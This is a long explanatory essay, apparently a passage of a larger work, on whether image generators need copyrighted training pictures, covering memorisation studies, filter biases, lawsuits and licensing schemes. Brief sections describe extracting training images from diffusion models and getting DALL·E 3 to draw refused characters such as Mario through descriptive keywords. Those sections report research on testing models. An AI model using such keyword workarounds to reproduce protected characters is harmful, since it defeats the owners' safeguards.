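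Characters, logos and recent artworks are different, because what the image shows is itself protected. A model can't learn to draw Spider-Man without seeing some version of the character, so no substitute can replace the copyrighted content. A developer who wants the model to draw him needs Marvel's permission or a legal exception, but other developers lose nothing by leaving out pictures of him.

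### Learning to paint from photographs

Art seems to be another subject that a model must be trained on to draw. Ren and colleagues estimate that 32.9% of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, or more than 191 million, contained artwork. They asked whether a model needs such pictures in its main training, or pretraining, if somebody later shows it a few paintings.

The photograph-only model had the same design as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and was trained on 9.11 million photographs. The filter let through some sculptures and logos, and based on a hand check of 10,000 pictures, the whole set could contain up to about 2,700 paintings. That is still very little art compared with Stable Diffusion's training data.

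The team then chose 17 artists with distinctive styles and trained an adapter for each, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's output. The adapters learned from 22 paintings per artist on average, or about 370 in total. Training minimised the sum of two errors:

L = ‖ε̂′(x, c + style) − ε‖² + 50 ‖ε̂′(x, c) − ε̂(x, c)‖²

Here x is a noisy painting, c describes its content, ε is the added noise, and ε̂ and ε̂′ are the predictions of the original and adapted models. The first term trains the model to predict the noise in the artist's paintings when the prompt includes a phrase for the style. The second penalises any change in its predictions when the prompt omits that phrase. The model therefore learns to connect the style with the phrase and otherwise generates images as before.

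To measure the results, the team used a program that scores how closely a picture's style resembles the artist's paintings:

| How the model got the style | Main training | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on 9 to 50 paintings | Photographs only | 0.34 |
| Artist's name in the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.22 |
| StyleAligned | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.47 |
| StyleAligned | Photographs only | 0.22 |

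StyleAligned is a method that copies the style of a reference picture without any further training.

In the user study, 42 people gave 2,242 usable answers. They preferred the adapted model's style to that of Stable Diffusion with the artist's name (76%), and more often picked the adapted model's pictures as the closest to real artworks (17.5% to 11.1%). The adapted model followed the content of the prompt slightly less well, scoring 0.21 against 0.26.

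The 76% figure comes from a somewhat unfair comparison, because one model had just been trained on the artist's paintings while the other was given only the artist's name. In a better test, Ren and colleagues gave both models the same adapter training and compared them on restyling existing pictures. People rated the photograph-only model about as highly as Stable Diffusion. Only Stable Diffusion had previously been trained on millions of artworks, so that earlier training apparently added little for these 17 styles.

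The StyleAligned results, however, show that art in the main training lets a model copy a style from a reference picture without further training. The photograph-only model was much worse at this, and when participants compared its adapter with StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion, they chose the adapter only 31.5% of the time. A developer who leaves art out of the main training has to train an adapter for each style. At 22 pictures each, a thousand styles would need about 22,000 pictures, few enough to license individually.

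The experiment separates pictures by whether they are art, not by whether they are copyrighted. Meta licensed the original photographs from a company that works with photographers before publishing them. The 17 artists are also mostly painters, so the results may not extend to comics, technical drawings or game graphics.

To find out where the styles came from, Ren and colleagues used a program that estimates which training pictures most influenced an output. The top five were all Picasso paintings for a picture in Picasso's style, but photographs for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein. The researchers suggest that ordinary photographs may already contain much of what a model needs for painting, such as colour, shape and composition.

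These results weaken the claim that developers need millions of artworks, but they don't help artists much. Ren and colleagues warn that restricting training data may not protect a style if a few pictures are enough to reproduce it. Removing an illustrator's work from every large dataset makes imitation somewhat harder, because users have to collect about 20 of her pictures instead of typing her name, but they can probably find more than that on her portfolio site.

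### Artist names in Stable Diffusion 2.0

When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, many users complained that artists' names no longer worked in prompts. The best-known example was Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator whose name had been one of the most popular additions to prompts. Emad Mostaque, the company's chief executive at the time, told The Verge that it had not filtered out artists, although many people assumed it had deleted the artists' pictures. If he was right, the release did not test what happens when a developer removes artists.

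Stability AI had instead replaced the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the rest of the model. Earlier versions used OpenAI's CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs that it never released. Version 2.0 used an open alternative trained on LAION's data. If OpenAI's pairs included many artists' names beside their work, CLIP would have learned to give each name a distinctive set of numbers, which the image-drawing part of Stable Diffusion could then connect with a style. With the new encoder, the same name apparently carried less information.

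The company also introduced a much stricter filter for sexual content, which may have removed some figure paintings. It made both changes at once, and users' complaints aren't a measurement, so the release doesn't show how much each change contributed. Nor does it show the effect of deleting an artist's work, since Mostaque said nobody had deleted any.

The episode shows that an artist's name can stop working as a prompt while the artist's pictures stay in the training data. An artist who types her own name into a model and gets nothing that resembles her work can't conclude that the developer left it out.

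### What quality filters choose

Developers usually filter the images they collect for quality before training, and the automatic filters are more likely to keep pictures that professionals made or sell. This could mean that professional pictures are better for training, or only that they happen to have some trait the filters select for.

Hong and colleagues studied a filter that uses CLIP scores to keep the 30% of CommonPool whose images and captions match best. It kept about 65% of the images from stock-photo sites but only about 15% of those from social networks. As a result, the stock-photo sites' share of the dataset more than doubled. The 20 websites with the highest share of images kept included Shutterstock, 123RF and Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to one another. The filter also kept a much larger share of images from American and British news sites than from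 news sites elsewhere.

Customers find stock agencies' pictures by searching, so the agencies have good reason to write accurate descriptions, which raise the CLIP score. The filter may therefore favor these pictures more for their captions than for their photography. If so, a developer can get much of the same benefit by using a program to write new captions for licensed pictures, as was done for CommonCanvas and Public Domain 12M.

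Other filters assess the picture itself. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined LAION's aesthetics predictor, which scores pictures for attractiveness. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures that LAION had selected using this predictor. About 1.2 billion pictures from LAION-5B score at least 4.5, but only about 625,000 score at least 6.5. More than half of those 625,000 come from 25 web domains, including DeviantArt, Redbubble, SmugMug and 500px, where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work. A developer who uses this filter to improve quality therefore gets a higher share of pictures from people like Ana Ruiz.

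The predictor's taste is fairly narrow. Its scores came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Taylor and colleagues ran it on WikiArt, an online collection of mostly modern art, and found that it preferred realistic landscapes, city views and portraits:

| Artist | Works tested | Works scoring at least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès, painter of Paris street scenes | 214 | 208 |
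| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 0 |

Picasso, Dalí and Warhol are all still under copyright in Europe, so the predictor doesn't score pictures higher just because they are copyrighted. The team also ran it on 249,351 public-domain pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, many of them of objects such as pots and coins. European paintings had the highest median score of any department, at 5.73. Of the museum's pictures, 177 (0.07%) reached 6.5, compared with about 0.05% of the 1.2 billion web pictures that LAION had already selected for their looks. By this measure, attractive pictures are about as common in the museum's collection as on the web.

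MONET's comparison changed too many things at once to show how much its filters contributed. Better-looking training pictures also don't guarantee a better model. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested 13 image generators released between 2022 and 2025. They had the generators draw 500 pictures of each of 200 kinds of object, trained object-recognition programs on only these pictures, and tested the programs on real photographs.

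The newer generators followed prompts better and made more attractive pictures, but programs trained on those pictures were worse at recognising real objects. The newer generators' pictures clustered around a narrow, polished look and left out much of the variety in real photographs. When the prompts were only object names, generators with higher GenEval scores tended to do worse in this test. Detailed prompts helped, but the pictures still covered too little of the range found in real photographs.

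Adamkiewicz and colleagues didn't trace this to the training data, and the cause may be later tuning towards pictures people like. But their results make it harder to argue that a broad source automatically produces a broad model. They also suggest a weakness in the evidence for licensed models. A model can match its rivals on GenEval while covering fewer kinds of picture, because GenEval doesn't measure variety.

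### Fairer pictures of people

Brooks's claim that large datasets make AI less biased has precedent in legal scholarship. In *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, Levendowski (2018) argued that copyright makes AI systems less fair because developers who fear being sued choose material that is easy to get and legally safe, which Levendowski calls "biased, low-friction data".

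Sources that carry little copyright risk can be unrepresentative. Researchers use a collection of 1.6 million emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed after a fraud, because the emails are freely available and nobody is likely to sue, but Enron's employees were not typical of people who write emails. Public-domain books mostly come from a time when publishers printed few women or Black authors. Wikipedia is openly licensed and modern, but a 2011 survey found that only 8.5% of its editors were women.

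Levendowski argues that adding copyrighted works makes the biased material a smaller share of a dataset and lets developers choose works that fill particular gaps. Levendowski adds that larger datasets tend to produce more accurate systems and that most newcomers can't afford to license enough material, and concludes that American fair use should allow developers to use copyrighted works. Authors Alliance (2024) lists other scholars with similar views, including Mehtab Khan and Alex Hanna, who argue that researchers may need copyrighted works to audit datasets for bias. Their claim is narrower, because an auditor can examine a picture without training a commercial generator on it.

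Copyrighted works are biased too, as Levendowski acknowledges. The article opens with the example of word2vec, a Google tool that represents words as numbers and that completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Google had trained it on copyrighted news articles, some of which it had licensed. In *Bias mitigation using the copyright doctrine of fair use* (2017), Fast Forward Labs accepts the legal argument but expects fair use to reduce bias rather than fix it, because recent textbooks may be no less biased than Wikipedia.

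Hong and colleagues found that the raw web data in CommonPool, an image dataset, was uneven even before filtering. In a sample of pictures with exactly one face, software classified about two-thirds of the people as white. The CLIP filter then widened several of the gaps. It kept 48% of image-text pairs with English text but at most 35% of those in any other common language, and it was more likely to discard pictures from non-Western websites and pairs that mentioned LGBTQ+ people. It kept 28% of the pictures of men and 25% of those of women. However, pictures that the software classified as showing Black people passed more often than those it classified as showing white people.

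Taylor and colleagues found that LAION's aesthetics predictor was more likely than average to place pictures in the top group if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if they mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. They also caution that including more people in the training data can worsen the harms from image generators, so being left out isn't always a disadvantage.

A developer who collects the whole web for fairness and then applies such a filter removes some of the diversity that was supposed to justify the collection. The developer could use web data with a different filter. But fairness can't explain why a dataset includes billions of unlicensed pictures if nobody checked who was still represented after filtering.

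Licensed collections have gaps too. Public Domain 12M, for example, over-represents Western countries. Filling particular gaps, as Levendowski suggests, would help and doesn't require a broad crawl. By the formula from Udandarao and colleagues, a few thousand pictures of a group that hardly appears in a dataset would make far more difference than another billion pictures in the same proportions as before. A developer could pay photographers in Lagos or Dhaka to take such pictures, with the subjects' consent.

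### Changing the owner and nothing else

Few of these experiments isolate one property of the training pictures, and none of them changes only the ownership:

| Comparison | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of LAION with the full training set | Number of pictures | Where they came from |
| Rare with common subjects, by Udandarao and colleagues | Number of pictures of each subject | Dataset and model |
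| Style adapters on two models, by Ren and colleagues | Art in the main training, but also the number of pictures | Paintings shown afterwards |
| CommonCanvas with a model trained on LAION | Ownership, but also the subjects and the size of the network | Roughly the number of pictures |

A direct test would need two datasets, one licensed and one not, with the same number of pictures of the same subjects from the same years. The developer would caption both with the same program and train an identical model on each. The two models would probably perform about equally well, since training doesn't use information about who owns a picture.

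Building the licensed dataset might be more informative than comparing the models. The developer would have to find a licensed match for each unlicensed picture, and the subjects without a match would show what only unlicensed pictures can add. These would include protected characters, and probably much recent illustration and many product photographs, but not subjects like boats in fog.

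## What keeping the works costs, and whether difficulty or benefit excuses it

A developer who keeps copyrighted pictures avoids the work of finding them and gets whatever they add to the model, but risks a lawsuit. The model may also copy the owners' pictures or draw customers away from them. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), who work for the reinsurance company Munich Re, warn in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* that a generated copy of a protected picture could bring legal liability and financial losses for the user as well as the developer.

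### Getting training pictures back out of a model

Image generators rarely reproduce a training picture, but they can. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, showed this for Stable Diffusion 1.4. (Researchers often cite the study under the name of Nicholas Carlini, another member of the team.)

The team expected the model to memorise pictures it had seen many times, so they used CLIP to find near-duplicates in the training data and picked the 350,000 most duplicated pictures. They used each picture's caption as a prompt and generated 500 pictures from it, 175 million in all. A model normally draws something different each time. If at least 10 of the 500 came out almost identical, a program flagged them as a probable copy. The team then measured the distance between the generated picture a and the training picture b:

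ℓ₂(a, b) = √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of the two pictures at the same point, and d is the number of values. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and the maximum is 1. The team counted a picture as a copy if the distance was 0.15 or less. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

By this measure, 94 pictures were copies. The team also checked the top 1,000 candidates by eye and counted 109 copies in total, although the paper's figures don't quite add up. That total is about one copy for every 3,200 captions, and these were the captions most likely to produce copies. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The team also tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures in the dataset and got no copies.

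About 35% of the copied pictures had a copyright notice that didn't allow free reuse. Another 61% had no notice, but many were probably protected anyway.

Google's Imagen did worse, reproducing 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training pictures and 3 of 500 unusual pictures that each appeared only once. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to Imagen's larger network and its longer training on a smaller dataset. If they are right, switching to a small licensed dataset could increase memorisation, though of pictures whose owners had agreed to the training.

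Models that produce better images may also leak more about their training data. Researchers trained small models on a standard set of tiny pictures and tested whether an outsider could tell which pictures a model had been trained on. When the test was set to wrongly flag 1% of the pictures a model had not been trained on, it identified 7% of the training pictures for the model with the worst image quality, as measured by FID, and nearly all of them for the model with the best.

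### What newer models still copy

Repeated pictures cause much of the copying, so developers can prevent a lot of it by removing duplicates, which doesn't require knowing who owns them. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that exact copies are much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data.

Removing duplicates doesn't stop all copying. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that even models trained on deduplicated data produced "template" copies, which match a training picture except in some parts. Online shops publish many pictures that differ only in, say, the pattern on a product, and a duplicate filter presumably keeps them all. Webster extracted training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney v4. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) reports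 that very unusual pictures and overlong training also cause copying, so a few cases of copying remain even with carefully cleaned datasets.

Part of the memorization in Stable Diffusion 1.4 seems to have been an accident of design. The model reads every prompt as a block of 77 tokens and fills the space left after a short prompt by repeating the marker that ends the text. The text encoder stores a summary of the whole prompt in that marker, so a short prompt gives the model dozens of nearly identical summaries. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, tested 458 prompts that each reliably reproduced one training picture. The model still drew a similar picture when they blanked out the numbers for the prompt's own words, but not when they kept only those numbers.

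Kim and No suppressed the copying without retraining by using a different filler and hiding the end marker. Exact copying had already largely disappeared in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses another filler. That version was also trained on different data, so the filler may not fully explain the change. They add that nobody has systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.

Ana Ruiz's photograph of two boats has only a few copies on the web, so these studies suggest that a model is unlikely to reproduce it. She has more reason to worry about competition, because a magazine that needs a picture of boats in fog can generate one.

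### Why "videogame, plumber" produces Mario

Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem for owners of famous characters. A model can still draw Mario because it has learned what he looks like from thousands of different pictures.

A prompt can produce a character without naming it because of how models learn. If most training pictures captioned with "videogame" and "plumber" show Mario, a model given those words will probably draw him. He et al. found that 20 keywords common in captions naming a character were better at producing it than a 60-word description. DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named Mario or Batman but drew both from descriptive keywords.

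*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a study of artificial data, found that models can become biased towards the most common features of their training pictures long before they memorise whole pictures. This may add to the explanation, since Mario's red cap and moustache appear in almost every picture of him while the background changes. The study didn't test characters, though.

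Newer models still do this. Sony AI tested 14 image generators with prompts that named a character or logo, described it in about 30 words, or only listed keywords. According to *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), all 14 produced recognisable intellectual property as of March 2026. The test also included celebrities, whose faces copyright doesn't protect.

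### Four lawsuits over training pictures

The owners of such works have taken several developers to court, and more cases keep coming. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright lawsuits in the United States in that month alone. In the four main image cases, the courts have decided very little about training:

| Case | What the owners allege | What the court has decided about training |
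|---|---|---|
| Getty v. Stability AI (Britain) | Training on millions of Getty's pictures | Nothing, because Getty withdrew that claim |
| Andersen v. Stability AI and others (US) | Training on artists' work from LAION's lists | The copyright claims can proceed |
| Disney and Universal v. Midjourney (US) | Training on pictures of the studios' characters | Midjourney must hand over its training data |
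| EVOX v. Stability AI and others (US) | Training on about 104,000 car photographs from LAION's lists | Nothing yet |

Getty withdrew its claim over Stability AI's training during the 2025 trial because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. It then argued that the model itself was an illegal copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court disagreed, because the model's weights don't store the pictures. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains. The appeal may settle whether a model counts as a copy, but not whether the training was lawful. Getty has also sued in California.

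In August 2024, a California judge in the Andersen case found a group of artists' claims plausible enough to continue. The court has apparently not ruled on fair use.

PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order of 29 September in the Midjourney case. Midjourney must copy into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers all the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The copy must include captions, metadata and any embeddings Midjourney has kept, and a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. Because Midjourney chose to answer the studios' questions by producing its records, the studios must search the data themselves. They should be able to find many copies of their films by using a copy detector.

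EVOX, an automotive photography company, sued Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt in July 2026. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) sets out the defence. Stability AI argues that the training was fair use and that EVOX sued too late, because Stable Diffusion and LAION's lists were public by October 2022 and the law allows three years to sue. Runway and DeviantArt add that they didn't train the model. The hearing is set for 11 January 2027.

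The argument about lateness can also be used against developers, because it assumes that EVOX could have found its photographs in a public list of billions four years ago. If so, Stability AI could presumably have found them too, at least with EVOX's catalogue to compare against.

The case also shows how much money a developer risks by relying on fair use. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work that the owner registered in time, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If each of the 104,000 photographs counted separately, the minimum would be $78 million. At Freepik's bulk price of 3 cents a picture, licensing the same number would have cost about $3,000. EVOX has to win first, and a court might count a whole catalogue as one work, which would greatly reduce the damages. Still, the difference is so large that a licence, where one is on sale, can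 be the cheaper choice even if the chance of losing is small.

### Fair use in the United States

American courts decide whether unlicensed copying is fair by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. None of these directly concerns how hard it would have been to get permission.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California applied the test to AI training in cases about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Alsup stressed that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the model gave users copies of their books. This part of his reasoning applies poorly to image generators, since Disney alleges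 that Midjourney gives users images of its characters.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the authors had presented so little evidence of harm. Chhabria thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works even if those works don't copy the originals. Alsup had rejected that idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would create more competition.

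If other courts follow Chhabria, developers of image models may face a greater legal risk than Meta did. Few readers would accept a generated novel in place of one by their favourite author, but many businesses that buy stock photographs only need a picture of a certain thing. Photographers and agencies could cite any fall in their sales as evidence of market harm, though they would have to show that AI caused it.

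In September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training. ROSS Intelligence had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to build a competing search tool. The court upheld a ruling that this copying was not fair use, as Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports. The judges stressed that the case wasn't about generative AI, but lawyers expect copyright owners to test the reasoning in other AI cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

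The ruling is about text. The closest parallel with images would be a company that trained on an agency's catalogue to sell stock pictures. A general image generator is a weaker parallel, because people also use it for jokes, sketches and private projects for which no agency would have sold them a picture.

The US Copyright Office's pre-publication report on AI training, released in May 2025, covers every kind of work, including images. The Office concludes that some training will be fair use and some won't. Training for research or analysis is more likely to qualify. A company is less likely to qualify if it copies huge numbers of works to make commercial products that compete with them, especially if it got the copies illegally. The Office also accepted that flooding a market can count as harm. Its report isn't binding, and the two California judges had already read it when they disagreed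 about market flooding.

### Britain and the European Union

British law lets people mine copyrighted works without permission only for non-commercial research. The government has dropped its plan for a wider exception that copyright owners could opt out of, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain still needs licences. But under the High Court's ruling in the Getty case, a company can train a model abroad and offer it in Britain. Unless the Court of Appeal changes that ruling, the licensing requirement mostly encourages developers to train elsewhere.

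A Munich court took the opposite view of what a model contains. In a case brought by GEMA, the German music collecting society, it found that the music generator Suno had infringed copyright both by copying songs for training and by memorising them in the model. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in altered form. They relied on people being able to extract the songs from the model.

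For images, that reasoning would help the owners of pictures that can be extracted from a model. In the 2023 count, 109 of the 350,000 most likely candidates could be extracted from Stable Diffusion, and the number is probably lower for later models. The reasoning might help Nintendo, since it is easy to get a model to produce Mario, but it wouldn't help Ruiz.

The EU's highest court hasn't yet ruled in the Hungarian case about Google's Gemini, which *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (McDermott, 2026) calls the first generative AI case to reach the court. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November. He was fairly permissive about training but suggested that Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The case concerns news articles. If the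 court applied the same approach to images, developers could train on works whose owners hadn't opted out but would have to stop their models from generating copyrighted characters such as Spider-Man.

### Does difficulty excuse using the works?

In 1982, the legal scholar Wendy Gordon made a respectable version of the argument from difficulty, proposing that courts should excuse unlicensed use when the market has failed. To be excused, the user must have had no reasonable way to buy permission, the use must serve the public, and the owners must keep most of their incentive to create.

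Ruiz's photograph meets the first condition because tracing her would cost far more than the licence. The Copyright Office accepts a version of this argument. The Office reasons that if developers can't overcome the obstacles to licensing some kinds of work, those works have no licensing market to harm, and the fourth factor may favour the developer. Where owners do sell licences, the same factor counts against using the works for free.

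Agencies do sell licences for training. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) cites a six-year agreement under which Shutterstock supplies training data to OpenAI. Getty agreed a licensing deal with OpenAI in June 2026, but *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes it as an agreement to display pictures, so it is weaker evidence of a market for training licences. A developer who finds Ruiz too hard to trace can't claim that about Getty, Disney or EVOX, which have catalogues, legal departments and price lists.

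So difficulty can excuse keeping at most part of the dataset. Even there the excuse is troubling, because it works best against hobbyists and freelancers, who are the hardest to find and the least able to sue, while agencies get paid because they are easy to find. A court may also not want to reward developers for a difficulty they partly created.

Critics see compliance as an ordinary business cost. Judge Chhabria made this point about Meta, dismissing the idea that rulings against developers would stop the technology. He wrote that if the works are as necessary as companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them. This seems right for agency pictures, which are cheap in bulk. But spending more won't help developers identify photographers whose names nobody recorded.

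Midjourney has tried a related defence. It wants the court to make the studios suing it reveal how they use AI themselves (Moon, 2026, *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*). According to *Midjourney* (Syzov, 2026), the company hopes the records will show that training on unlicensed works is normal in the industry, even among the studios. But a common practice can be unlawful. The studios' own use of unlicensed works also wouldn't show that Midjourney had no way to get permission, because film studios can certainly afford to ask for it.

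### Does a better model justify it?

The benefit of a model is legally relevant because American courts ask whether a use creates something new and valuable to the public. Defenders can make a strong case that millions of people who can't draw can now illustrate a school project or plan a kitchen, and that each training picture contributes almost nothing to this. On this view, requiring permission for every picture would give up a large public benefit to protect very small private interests.

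However, the small contribution of each picture supports both sides. If Ruiz's photograph adds almost nothing to the model, the developer loses almost nothing by leaving it out. The developer's claim depends on the value of all such pictures together, so the owners' losses have to be added together too. A photographer loses customers because the model trained on millions of pictures like hers, not because it trained on any particular one.

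The developer should also count as a benefit only what the unlicensed works add beyond what licensed ones could provide. They seem to add little for everyday subjects. They probably add the most for protected characters and recent professional illustration, but there the model also competes most directly with the owners. A generator that draws excellent Disney characters is more useful to its customers and also does more harm to Disney's licensing business. The improvement is a reason to pay for the works, much as a studio has to license the music that makes its film better.

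The argument from benefit is most convincing for the remaining pictures, such as holiday snapshots and photographs of odd household objects, which are useful, not for sale anywhere and barely affected by competition. Their owners also seem unlikely to lose money, although some would object for other reasons, such as privacy or a dislike of AI.

### Payment without individual permission

Collective licensing is meant to let developers pay owners without asking each one for permission. Under extended collective licensing, which is used in the Nordic countries, a society that represents many owners in a field can license the works of every owner in that field, including non-members, unless an owner opts out. The Copyright Office prefers to let the ordinary licensing market develop first, but it suggests this model for areas where the market fails. Parliaments could also create a statutory licence,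 which would allow training in return for a fee and might give owners no right to refuse. Many European countries already charge a similar fee on copying devices.

Such a scheme would deal with Peukert's main objection to free use with opt-outs, which is that owners earn nothing. It would also give developers legal certainty, which EVOX's claim suggests could be worth a lot to them. But the payments might be very small. Suppose a company with yearly revenue of $500 million pays 5% of it, and the society keeps a tenth for its costs. That leaves $22.5 million for the owners:

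| Who shares the money | Payment per picture | Ruiz, with 200 pictures | An agency with 100 million pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of all 5.5 billion pictures in Re-LAION-5B | 0.4 cents | $0.82 a year | about $409,000 a year |
| Only owners who come forward, with 5% of the pictures | 8 cents | $16 a year | about $8.2 million a year |

The second row also suggests how a society could avoid identifying every owner. Photographers would submit their pictures, and a copy detector would match them against the datasets. Developers would have to let the society search their data, which they have resisted, but the order against Midjourney shows that a court can make them do something similar. The society would have to guard against people claiming other photographers' pictures and agencies submitting huge numbers of near-identical ones.

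Artists who object to AI would still have reason to complain. For an illustrator who doesn't want a model to imitate her, $16 a year doesn't make up for losing the right to refuse, which a statutory licence could take away. An extended collective licence would let her opt out, though opting out pictures on the web has practical problems. Neither licence could replace the income she loses if clients stop hiring her.

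### Who could afford to ask

A rule that requires permission would threaten small developers most. Licensing 100 million pictures at Freepik's price would have cost roughly ten times as much as the computing for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A large technology company could easily afford that. A strict rule could therefore leave image generation to a few firms. Universities and volunteers would lose the ability to build open models, which researchers need to study memorisation. Most of the evidence about copying comes from Stable Diffusion because anyone can examine it and its training data.

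The current legal uncertainty also favours large firms, though. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion to settle a case, which no start-up could afford. Even a small developer with a good fair-use defence may run out of money before a court hears it.

Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small developers without letting everyone train for free. The European Union's research exception is one way, though companies can benefit from it too, as they do with LAION's lists. Another is a fee based on revenue, which would be zero for a free model, whereas a price per picture would burden the smallest projects most. Companies could avoid the revenue fee by building products on somebody else's free model, unless the law charged whoever earns money from the pictures the model makes.
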